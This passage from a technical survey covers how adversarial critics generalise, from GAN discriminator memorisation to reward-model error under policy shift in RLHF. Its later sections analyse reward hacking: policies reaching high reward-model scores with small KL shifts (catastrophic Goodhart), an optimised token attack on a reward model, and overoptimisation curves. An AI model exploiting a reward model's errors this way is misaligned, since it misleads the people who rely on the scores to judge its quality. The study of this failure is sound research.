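The GAN scored better only under the fresh critic on test images. That critic could detect copying because it was trained on 25 million samples from each generator, enough to learn a list of 50,000 images. In a similar comparison on small ImageNet photographs, copying 1,024 training images was enough to beat the GAN on FID. Beating it under the fresh critic took more than a million copied images, or 32,768 when the critic had a quarter as many channels per layer. This fits the theory that a larger critic can detect a longer list of memorised images.

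The GAN's own gap on CIFAR-10 was tiny, at 12.8 against 12.9. Gulrajani and colleagues found a substantial gap in a GAN with 18 million parameters trained on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, although its distances to both training and test images fell throughout the run.

These values are not guarantees, because the fresh critic can overfit the test images. Across 64 GANs, values from 10,000 test images were biased but correlated strongly with values from 1.29 million, so the smaller set may be enough to rank models. The measure may also favour generators trained against a similar critic. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) disputes the main claim and argues that neural net distances are not robust to memorising the training set.

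### Gradient penalties

Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, attribute the overfitting to the labels. As the generator improves, many of its images resemble real ones but are still labelled "generated", and a large discriminator learns to separate them from the real ones. To counter this, the paper penalises the discriminator's squared gradient at random points on the straight line between a real and a generated image. R1 penalises the gradient only at real images, where an overfitted discriminator may already be flat even if it is steep between real and generated images. That might explain why R1 did not raise BigGAN's validation accuracy.

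On samples from two Gaussians, Thanh-Tung and colleagues' penalty gave a score surface closer to the exact optimum than the alternatives did. They also trained GANs on handwritten digits with five discriminator updates per generator update, which encourages overfitting. With their penalty, recognisable digits appeared after 1,000 iterations, whereas GANs with other penalties or none learned nothing in 10,000. They define generalisation by comparing performance on training and held-out data, but these experiments show it only indirectly, through the score surface and the generator's output.

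### Distillation of image and video models

The survey *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026) describes many recent methods that use a discriminator to speed up diffusion models for images, video and super-resolution. The evidence of overfitting in these methods is mostly indirect, such as a loss that reaches zero or image quality that declines late in training.

Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, used a generator and a discriminator with 8 billion parameters each. Their software did not support the second derivatives needed for the R1 gradient penalty at that size, so they added slight noise to each real image and penalised the squared change in the discriminator's score. Without this penalty, the discriminator's loss fell to zero and the generator produced plain coloured images. Even with it, they stopped image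 training after 350 generator updates, before quality started to degrade. The discriminator could have reached zero loss either by memorising its training images or by recognising real flaws in every generated image. Testing it on held-out real images would help show which, because a discriminator that had memorised its training set would reject many of them. *VDOT++* (2026), a method for generating video in a few steps, uses the same kind of penalty and starts adversarial training only after 900 warm-up steps.

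Augmentation has helped less here than it did on small datasets. In *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025), it led to poor results, possibly because the diffusion models had already been pretrained with augmentation, while R1 improved performance significantly. More data still helped, lowering the FID from 3.62 with 200,000 images to 1.66 with 5 million. In *Adversarial Flow Models*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained one-step ImageNet generators from scratch and found a small benefit from augmentation. It lowered the FID from 3.98 to 3.86, or from 2.54 to 2.38 when a classifier also guided training.

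In *ROAD*, image quality declined late in training because the discriminator had adapted to one random mixing of the image features, although the decline looked like overfitting. The discriminator receives these features from a frozen image encoder after they are randomly mixed, and earlier methods draw the mixing once and keep it. With a fixed mixing, the best FID was 14.54, and two kinds of augmentation improved it only to 14.46 and 14.38. Redrawing the mixing every 5,000 steps improved it to 12.08. The discriminator's mean scores for real and generated images differed by about 5.0 under the original mixing and about 0 under a new one. Scores on held-out images might not reveal this failure, because those images would pass through the same mixing.

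Some engineers add noise to real and generated images before passing them to the discriminator. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025) reports that this made adversarial training of its fast video models significantly more stable. According to *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026), with almost clean images, a discriminator can memorise real samples and drive the generator towards a few kinds of image, while heavy noise hides the structure the discriminator needs. The FID was 2.31 with moderately low noise and 9.98 with training restricted to high noise levels.

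*ZeroDiff++* (2026) supports the use of noise with a theorem. Multiplying each image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ and then adding Gaussian noise reduces the Wasserstein distance between training and validation images to at most $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ times its original value, because adding the same noise to both members of a matched pair doesn't change the distance between them. For a discriminator with slope at most $K$, the gap in mean scores is then at most $K\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ times the original distance, so setting $\bar\alpha = 0.25$ halves the limit. But the same argument also halves the limit on the difference between real and generated images, so noise helps only if it blurs the chance features of the training sample more than it blurs the generator's flaws.

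### What the remedies change in a bound

The other remedies are also useful only if they reduce the objective's sampling error by a larger factor than the distance. To lower the uniform bound on this error, a remedy has to change the class of critics $\mathcal F$ in a way that reduces its Rademacher complexity, because for a given $\delta$ only more real images reduce the bound's other term. Halving every critic's score halves the complexity, but it also halves the distance and leaves $r_v$ unchanged.

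Augmentation replaces each critic with its average over random transformations. The sample size $n$ stays the same, because altered copies of an image are not independent draws. Blacking out 90% of images at random would not make the generator produce black images, but it would shrink both the sampling error and the distance tenfold, leaving their ratio unchanged. Small shifts and rotations are more promising, because averaging over them weakens a critic that recognises one photograph pixel by pixel more than one that detects a general flaw.

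Spectral normalisation and gradient penalties can reduce the complexity term, but images are so far apart that a critic with a small slope can still memorise them. A colour image of 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values. If two such images differ by 0.5 in a typical value, the Euclidean distance between them is about 111, and a slope of 0.018 is enough to score one at $+1$ and the other at $-1$. BigGAN's discriminator memorised its training set despite using spectral normalisation.

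Early stopping leaves $\mathcal F$ unchanged, so it does not improve the uniform bound. It can improve a bound that depends on the course of training, such as a PAC-Bayesian bound whose KL divergence grows with the distance from the initial weights. A large pretrained discriminator may not move far in a few hundred updates, so its initial weights are an attractive centre for the prior. In the video work by Lin, Xia and colleagues, however, those weights came from a diffusion model trained on the same datasets, which violates the condition that the prior must not depend on the examples in the bound.

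Held-out images easily give a non-vacuous bound on a single large discriminator's rejection rate. If BigGAN's discriminator rejects 50% of 50,000 validation images, its true rejection rate for real images is at most 0.506 with 95% confidence. Certifying the same rate from the training images would be much harder. The PAC-Bayesian bound almost always holds. If it holds for a posterior that rejects 2% of 1.3 million training images but 47% of new ones, the KL divergence between posterior and prior must be at least about 700,000 nats, so the bound cannot be below 0.47 for any choice of prior.

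An upper bound on the distance between real and generated images is harder to obtain. Mbacke and colleagues computed non-vacuous bounds for Wasserstein GANs, but on synthetic data. The newly trained critic that Gulrajani and colleagues used does not give an upper bound for photographs, because gradient descent may fail to find the best critic in the class.

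## What is lost when the generator's outputs or the real data shift?

A shift in the real data loosens a guarantee on an integral probability metric (IPM) by at most the distance the data have moved, which an engineer can estimate from unlabelled samples. A shift in the generator's outputs is more harmful, because when a generator trains against a frozen critic, the critic can have a tiny certified average error and still give the wrong score to everything the generator produces.

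### When the real data move

Suppose an engineer trained a generator on photographs from one camera, with distribution $P$, and now wants images like those from another camera, with distribution $P'$. The argument that relates $P$ to a finite sample from it also works for $P$ and $P'$, and gives the triangle inequality

$$d_{\mathcal F}(P',Q) \le d_{\mathcal F}(P,Q) + d_{\mathcal F}(P,P').$$

If the training distance is 0.10, the sampling error is at most 0.05 and the two cameras' photographs are 0.08 apart, the distance from the generator to the new photographs is at most 0.23. The 0.08 term does not involve $Q$, so it can be measured once and used for every generator, including any trained later. The f-GAN objective does not obey the triangle inequality but, as with sampling error, it changes by at most the IPM between $P$ and $P'$ over the same critics.

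To estimate $d_{\mathcal F}(P,P')$, we take a sample of photographs from each camera and train a new critic to tell them apart. The class of critics has to be small enough for the estimate to generalise. If the critic does not reach the supremum, the bound on the generator will be too low.

A single discriminator is even easier to check, because every new photograph is known to be real. If the discriminator that rejected 20% of the old photographs rejects 35% of the new ones and still accepts 40% of generated images, its error has risen from 0.30 to 0.375. For a reward model, the equivalent of a new camera is a new mix of prompts. The answers to those prompts don't come with labels, so checking whether the model scores them correctly requires new human judgements.

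### A critic that is nearly always right and a policy that is always misjudged

Let $\mathcal D$ be the distribution of prompts and responses on which a reward model was trained and tested, and $\mathcal D'$ the distribution that the policy produces after training against that reward model. Suppose that true quality and the reward model's score both run from 0 to 1, and that the score equals true quality except in a region $A$, which has probability 0.001 under $\mathcal D$. In $A$, true quality is 0 and the score is 1.

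The average absolute error under $\mathcal D$ is 0.001. A held-out test on 10,000 fresh responses would typically include about ten from $A$, and the exact binomial method would then certify an average error of at most 0.0017. If a policy outputs only responses from $A$, its average score is 1 and its true quality is 0, so the reward model is wrong by the full range on every response. The certificate is still correct, but it bounds the average error only for responses drawn from $\mathcal D$.

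This policy is not very far from the initial one. The way to move all the probability into $A$ with the smallest KL divergence from the initial policy is to multiply the probability of each response there by 1,000. The log density ratio is then $\ln 1000$ everywhere in $A$, so the KL divergence is 6.9 nats.

The usual penalty on KL divergence may not prevent the move. If the policy maximises its average score minus $\beta$ times the divergence, the optimum reweights the initial probabilities in proportion to $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$. If every response outside $A$ scores 0.5, the optimal policy takes 13% of its responses from $A$ with $\beta = 0.1$ and 96% with $\beta = 0.05$. In the second case, the average score rises from the initial policy's 0.50 to 0.98, while true quality falls from 0.50 to 0.02.

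### What a limit on KL divergence still guarantees

Let $e$ be the critic's error on one output, with values in $[0,1]$. Its mean can differ between two distributions by at most their total variation, and Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by the square root of half the KL divergence. So

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D'}\, e \le \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\, e + \sqrt{\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal D'\|\mathcal D)}.$$

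A shift of 0.02 nats can add 0.1 to the average error, and a shift of 0.5 nats can add 0.5. From 2 nats on, the bound is vacuous. Two nats is a small shift for text, because the divergence accumulates over the response. A 200-token response reaches it at 0.01 nats per token.

When the original error is small, the coin divergence $\mathrm{kl}$ from the PAC-Bayesian proof gives a much tighter bound. Recording only whether the critic erred cannot increase the divergence between two distributions, so $\mathrm{kl}(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D'} e\,\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D} e) \le \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal D'\|\mathcal D)$. For an average error of 0.001 and a shift of 1 nat, this bounds the new error by 0.22, compared with 0.71 from Pinsker's inequality. At 2 nats the bound is 0.39. It reaches 1 at 6.9 nats, which is exactly the KL divergence of the policy confined to $A$, so no bound that uses only the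 average error and the KL divergence can be tighter.

Many reward models have no fixed range, since they end in a linear layer whose output can be any number. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) assumes light tails instead of a bounded range. If the reward under the initial policy is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with that standard deviation, then no policy can raise the average reward by more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. The same argument works for the reward model's error $e$, because the change of measure applied to $\lambda e$ bounds $\lambda$ times the rise in mean error by $\mathrm{KL} + \lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, and the best $\lambda$ gives $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$. Errors in $[0,1]$ have $\sigma \le 1/2$, which recovers the Pinsker bound. With $\sigma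 = 0.1$, a shift of 10 nats adds at most 0.45 to the mean error.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The condition on the tails is essential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward under the initial policy is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the initial policy. A reward is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$.

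Raising the probability of rewards above a high threshold $t$ to $c/t$ increases the mean reward by about $c$ or more, because those rewards all exceed $t$. The KL divergence from the original distribution is roughly $\frac ct \ln\frac{c/t}{\Pr(R>t)}$, which tends to zero as $t$ grows if the rewards are heavy-tailed.

Suppose that rewards exceed $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$ under a reference policy, and that a new policy produces rewards above 10,000 once in a thousand responses instead of once in a trillion. The average reward in that tail is 15,000, so the mean rises by about 15, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.02 nats. With a threshold of a million and a probability of $10^{-5}$, the gain is the same but the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the reference policy has an exponential tail, $\Pr(R>t) = e^{-t}$, raising the mean by 10 in this way requires a divergence of close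 to 10 nats at any large threshold.

If the extreme rewards come from the reward model's mistakes, almost none of this gain is real. The policy behaves like the initial one on 99.9% of its responses, so its true quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, which is a little strong because the policy doesn't get much worse. The name refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

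Light tails rule out this failure, but they don't guarantee that optimisation helps. Kwa and colleagues show that true quality grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens if it is itself unbounded, both it and the error are light-tailed, and the two are independent. They think independence probably fails in practice, and give an example of how much depends on it. True quality $V$ is a standard Gaussian, and the error has mean zero everywhere, with a standard deviation of 2 where $V$ lies between $-1$ and 1 and no error elsewhere. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the noisy middle. As the threshold for selection rises, average true quality tends to 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but within the noisy range a higher $V$ still makes a very high score more likely.)

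To see whether real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a small model based on Pythia 1.4B and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. On 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model, Starling's scores looked approximately normal. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked approximately normal, while Starling's were ambiguous. Because random sampling reveals little about the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring one they found in 1% of responses would raise the average score by only about 0.02, but would add about 13 nats of KL divergence from the Llama model, which almost never writes that sequence.

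A stronger search might find heavier reward tails. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), an attack that optimised token sequences against a different reward model under a KL penalty produced rewards with heavier tails than a normal distribution. Measurements taken before optimisation may therefore understate how heavy the tails become under optimisation.

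Bounding the reward prevents the failure, but it can misrepresent a goal that is itself heavy-tailed, such as a trading system's profit. Bounding would not have helped in region $A$, where every score was already between 0 and 1.

### The coverage coefficient

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio, so it charges little for making a very rare output much more common. Squaring the ratio charges far more. Write $w = \mathcal D'/\mathcal D$ for the density ratio. The coverage coefficient is

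$$C = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\, w^2} = \sqrt{1+\chi^2(\mathcal D'\|\mathcal D)},$$

where $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence, the mean of $(w-1)^2$ under $\mathcal D$. It equals 1 when nothing has shifted, and it is infinite if the policy produces outputs that never occur under $\mathcal D$. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, use it to bound the error of a reward model on a new policy's responses, in two steps:

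1. Rewrite the mean error under the new distribution as a weighted mean under the old one, $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D'}\, e = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}[w\,e]$.
2. Apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives $|\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D'}\, e| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D} w^2}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D} e^2}$.

The error under the new distribution is therefore at most $C$ times the root mean square error under the old one. For the policy confined to $A$, $C$ is $\sqrt{1000} \approx 31.6$ and the root mean square error is $\sqrt{0.001} \approx 0.0316$. Their product is 1, so the bound holds with equality. In the heavy-tailed example, the 0.02-nat shift has a coverage coefficient of about 1,000.

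The drawback is that the bound uses the root mean square error, which is larger than the average error when mistakes are rare and severe. For a loss of 0 or 1, it is the square root of the error rate. An error rate of 0.30 gives a root mean square error of 0.55, and the bound is vacuous once $C$ reaches 1.83.

Tang and colleagues show that the coefficient $C$ is at most the product of two others, one for the change in prompts and one for the change in responses at the prompt where that change is largest. If programming questions rise from 10% to 40% of all prompts, the first coefficient is $\sqrt{0.4^2/0.1+0.6^2/0.9} \approx 1.41$. If the second is 1.5, $C$ is at most about 2.1. A single prompt with an unusually large change in responses can make this bound much larger than $C$ itself.

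### Best-of-n selection

Best-of-$n$ selection is the simplest way to optimise against a frozen reward model. It samples $n$ responses to a prompt from the initial policy and returns the one with the highest score. This shifts the distribution of returned responses without changing any weights, and the size of the shift can be computed exactly.

Rank all possible responses by score, and let $u$ between 0 and 1 be a response's quantile. The best of $n$ has a quantile below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so its density relative to the initial policy is the derivative, $nu^{n-1}$. The proof in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) puts this ratio into the formula for KL divergence and obtains $\ln n - (n-1)/n$. Squaring it instead gives

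$$C^2 = \int_0^1 n^2u^{2n-2}\,du = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

Mroueh derives equivalent expressions as upper bounds that also hold when rewards have ties. The table shows both kinds of bound for a reward model with a root mean square error of 0.1.

| $n$ | $C$ | Limit on the error from coverage | KL divergence (nats) | Rise in error allowed by Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
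| 16 | 2.9 | 0.29 | 1.8 | 0.96 |
| 64 | 5.7 | 0.57 | 3.2 | vacuous |
| 400 | 14.2 | 1.4 (vacuous) | 5.0 | vacuous |

The coverage bound becomes vacuous at $n = 200$ and the Pinsker bound at $n = 20$. Both are worst-case bounds, so the actual error can be smaller. For example, if the reward model is off by 0.1 on every response, its error on the selected response is also 0.1, however many responses there are to choose from.

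When errors are rare, a cruder argument gives a tighter bound. The density ratio $nu^{n-1}$ never exceeds $n$, so the average absolute error can grow at most $n$-fold. In the example with region $A$, this limits the error of best-of-64 to 0.064, compared with 0.18 from the coverage bound. The true error is 0.062, the probability that at least one of 64 responses falls in $A$.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a better selection rule could gain. It measures how far the selected response falls short of a good comparison policy in true reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the root mean square error on the initial policy's responses. The paper shows that for any selection rule and any attainable $C \ge 4$, there is a case where the rule falls at least $C\varepsilon/4$ short of a policy whose coverage coefficient is at most $C$. (The paper defines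 its coefficient as the square of the one used here.) No selection rule can therefore guarantee a shortfall smaller than the product of coverage and error, up to a constant factor.

Best-of-$n$ does not generally reach that limit. With $R$ the largest possible reward, its shortfall is at most of order

$$\frac{R\,C^2\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

The first term falls with $n$ because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because more draws also include more of the responses that the reward model overrates. This rise matches the calculation above, where $C$ grows like $\sqrt{n/2}$. At the best $n$, the shortfall is of order $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that this exponent cannot be improved for best-of-$n$. Ignoring constants, the shortfall at $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is about 0.046, compared with 0.01 if it were of order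 $\varepsilon$.

Their alternative penalises the chi-squared divergence. The resulting policy multiplies each response's initial probability by $\max((\text{score}-\lambda)/\beta, 0)$, where $\lambda$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. This multiplier grows linearly with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. In the region $A$ example with $\beta = 0.05$, the linear rule multiplies the probability of $A$ by 11, to about 1%, while the exponential rule multiplies it by 957. The same $\beta$ does not constrain the policy equally under the two penalties, so the comparison only illustrates the mechanism. But Huang and colleagues report that the KL-penalised policy can miss the best guarantee at every setting of $\beta$. Their method achieves that guarantee up to a constant, though choosing the ideal $\beta$ requires knowing $C$ and $\varepsilon$.

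### More prompts do not repair the reward model

In reinforcement learning, the coverage bound accounts for only part of the difference between the objective engineers measure and the one they want to know, which has the true reward, the exact penalty and unlimited prompts. They measure the policy's objective with the learned reward, on $n$ prompts with $K$ responses each. The penalty is computed from the log ratio of the policy's probability for each response to the initial policy's. Engineers often clip this log ratio to $[-\tau,\tau]$ so that a few extreme values don't destabilise training.

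Tang and colleagues bound the difference by the sum of three errors, for rewards in $[0,1]$:

- *Sampling error*, from using finitely many prompts and responses. For a policy fixed in advance it is at most $(1+2\beta\tau)\left(\sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2n)} + \sqrt{\ln(4/\delta)/(2nK)}\right)$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.
- *Reward-shift error*, at most $C$ times the reward model's root mean square error on its training distribution.
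- *KL-clipping error*, which is $\beta$ times the average amount that clipping removes from the log ratio.

Training chooses the policy after seeing the prompts, so Tang and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayesian version of their bound for a posterior $\rho$ over policies. It replaces $\ln(4/\delta)$ with $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\|\pi) + \ln(8/\delta)$ in the sampling error and averages the other two errors over $\rho$. Strictly, the sampling error also needs a small extra logarithm, like the one in Maurer's bound, because the proof tunes a constant after the posterior is known. The KL term compares distributions over the policy's weights and is separate from the penalty on the policy's responses.

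With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, $\beta = 0.05$, $\tau = 5$, $\delta = 0.05$ and a posterior 200 nats from the prior, the sampling error is at most 0.23. If the reward model's root mean square error is 0.1 and the average $C$ is 5.7, as for best-of-64, the reward shift adds at most 0.57. If clipping removes 0.2 nats on average, it adds 0.01, which brings the total bound to 0.81. Using a hundred times as many prompts with the same posterior reduces the bound on sampling error to 0.023 but doesn't change the other two terms, so the total bound is still 0.60.

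The bound can help an engineer choose the clipping threshold and the number of responses per prompt. A lower threshold reduces the sampling error but increases the clipping error. For a fixed policy, the best threshold in this example clips about 4% of the log ratios. If a further response costs as much as a new prompt, the best choice under the bound is one response per prompt. If a new prompt costs eight times as much as a further response, the best choice is four.

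Reward shift is harder to address. More preference data can reduce the reward model's error, and data closer to the current policy's responses can reduce $C$, but Tang and colleagues derive no rule for how many labels to collect. Nor can anyone measure the reward-shift term directly from ordinary data, because it uses the squared difference between the learned and true rewards, while preference labels only record which of two responses a person preferred. The theorem is therefore more useful for explaining what additional prompts cannot fix than for certifying a trained policy.

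### Two other meanings of coverage

A bound in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2026) seems more encouraging, but it assumes that the true reward is available for every response to the training prompts. Under that assumption, the trained policy's objective comes within order $n^{-1/2}$ of the best possible, up to logarithms, with no explicit dependence on the number of features. There is no learned critic, and so no reward shift. In the example with region $A$, the responses in that region would be scored as worthless during training.

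Li and colleagues use algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained policy's objective on any prompt can change when one training prompt is replaced. The reward is a linear function of a fixed vector of features describing the prompt and response. Their coverage assumption requires every feature vector to lie in the span of the variation seen in training, apart from a remainder that shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. A direction in feature space counts as covered even if training responses vary only slightly along it, but the constant in the bound is then larger.

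Gradient ascent adds an optimisation error of order $T^{-1/4}$ after $T$ steps, and stochastic gradient ascent adds one of order $T^{-1/8}$. Ignoring constants, matching the $n^{-1/2}$ rate for $n = 10{,}000$ prompts then takes about $10^8$ steps with gradient ascent and $10^{16}$ with stochastic gradient ascent. Simulations in 24 and 32 dimensions agreed with the rate in $n$. The paper warns that relying on a linear reward in safety-critical settings could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

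Coverage has yet another meaning in *Reward Model Generalization for Compute-Aware Test-Time Reasoning*, which analyses reward models that choose among $N$ chains of reasoning written by a fixed language model. Its PAC-Bayesian bound limits the reward model's average error on independent examples from one distribution. To analyse the choice, the paper assumes that the probability of drawing at least one good chain approaches 1 as $N$ grows. This is coverage of good answers by the language model, and it does not guarantee that the reward model was trained on data resembling the chains it will pick.

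The accuracy theorem then needs much more than a small average error. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the reward model's error must be at most $\varepsilon$ on all $N$ candidates at once, and the errors must be independent with mean zero. If $p_N$ is the probability of drawing a good chain and $\gamma$ is the gap in true reward between the best candidate and the next, the chosen answer is correct with probability at least

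$$p_N\left[1-\delta-(N-1)\,e^{-\gamma^2/(8\varepsilon^2)}\right].$$

The paper takes $\varepsilon$ from the PAC-Bayesian bound, but that bound limits only the average error, while $\varepsilon$ must limit the error on every candidate. In the example with region $A$, the average error is 0.001 but the worst is 1, and selecting the top-scoring candidate is likely to pick one with the worst error.

If every error is at most $\varepsilon$ and $\gamma$ exceeds $2\varepsilon$, this uniform limit alone guarantees that the best candidate has the highest score, however the errors depend on one another. For three or more candidates, the bracket is positive only when $\gamma$ is above $2.35\,\varepsilon$, so the exponential term never improves on this simpler argument.

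## What happened in experiments that optimised against a frozen critic?

In most of these experiments, true quality rose at first, then levelled off or fell as the policy continued to train against the critic. The decline was usually gradual, much slower than the coverage bound allows. A critic's held-out accuracy did not reliably predict the quality of the policy trained against it.

### Replacing the human raters

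Tracking true quality throughout training would take far more human ratings than most researchers can afford. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a second reward model. Their design has four steps:

1. Fix a large "gold" reward model, whose score counts as true quality by definition.
2. Sample pairs of responses from the initial policy, and record which one the gold model scores higher.
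3. Train a smaller "proxy" reward model on these comparisons and freeze it.
4. Optimise a policy against the proxy, recording the proxy score, the gold score and the KL divergence from the initial policy.

Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gold models are usually much larger than their proxies because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains, human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture fully. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses the same design, with an 8-billion-parameter gold model for its smaller policies and GPT-4.1 Nano for its larger ones.

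The design cannot test whether the gold model's preferences match what people want. Gao and colleagues also warn that the proxy's errors may be correlated with the gold model's, in which case the gold score would understate the damage.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and shift the scores so that the initial policy's average is 0. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows

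$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\ln d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and on the method. They chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, or 5.9 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$, or 10 nats.

For best-of-$n$, setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. It returns to its starting value at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak is at 4 nats, or about $n = 150$, and the gain disappears at 16 nats. For reinforcement learning, the same method gives a peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain disappears at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

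Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the proxy's size, so the gold score peaked at a higher KL divergence as the proxy grew. The size of the policy mattered much less. Gold scores for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

More preference data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. Held-out log loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes over the same data, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000 comparisons, compared with 0.693 for guessing.

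Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ to reach the same gold score, so a safe KL limit for one method does not carry over to the other. Adding a KL penalty stopped the policy from moving further, much as ending training early would, but did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

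Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall in gold score to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Random noise in the proxy cannot explain the fall, because if the proxy's score were the gold score plus independent Gaussian noise, choosing responses with higher proxy scores would always raise the average gold score, just by less than the proxy score.

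One example is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among ten sampled answers, a small proxy scored "A sponge" highest. Among 100, it scored a muddled sentence about a tornado highest. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to $-0.34$. Results for a single question are noisy, though, and the gold score was back up to 0.55 at 30,000 samples.

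The general shape of the curves is better supported than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. But the best-of-$n$ formula, a quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well.

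### Results on newer models

Gao and colleagues found no clear law for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried best-of-$n$ up to $n = 8{,}192$ and recorded the highest average gold score on new prompts.

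This peak was close to linear in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the fit had an $R^2$ of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for $\sqrt M$ and 0.571 for $M$. A fit to $\ln M$ did almost as well, at 0.990. When simulated noise changed a third of the labels, the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit still had an $R^2$ of around 0.95.

Their theory treats the gold scores of different responses as independent Gaussian draws with standard deviation $\sigma$. Moving the policy by $K$ nats can then raise its average score by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$, the light-tailed bound that Mroueh also derived. The data set a second limit. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses and give no information about any others. If a fraction $p$ of responses are candidates for a given prompt, the policy can do no better than pick the best of roughly $2pM$ known ones. Together, the two limits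 give

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the data limit from $3.8\sigma$ to $5.2\sigma$. The experiment supports the shape of this law better than its explanation, which assumes that scores are independent. The test responses were all new, so under that assumption the proxies could not have done better than random choice.

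Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied critics that are language models and compare two stories by writing out a judgement. Their 32-billion-parameter gold model learned from votes on Reddit stories. A 4-billion-parameter policy wrote pairs of stories, and a frozen judge of the same size chose between them. When the judge reasoned before giving its verdict, the policy's gold rating rose to 803 Elo points and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold model would prefer a story from the policy at its peak to one written after the fall about 85% of the time.

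An 8-billion-parameter policy trained against the same kind of judge peaked after about 130 steps, compared with 320 for the 4-billion-parameter policy. This does not necessarily contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared peaks by KL divergence, because a larger policy may move further at each step. Not every run showed a decline. With a judge that answered without reasoning, weakening the regularisation fifty-fold raised the best gold rating from about 360 to 1,120.

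A gold score can also rise while one kind of failure becomes more common. *CriticHack* (2026) found this in experiments with simulated robots, where the gold score was task success. The simulator measured both success and failure independently of the learned reward.

### A critic that cannot train a second policy

Engineers often train a critic and a policy together, collecting new comparisons of the policy's behaviour as it improves. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether the final critic could train a new policy from random initial weights. They froze the critic, trained the new policy against it and measured the policy's reward under the known formula that had generated the preferences.

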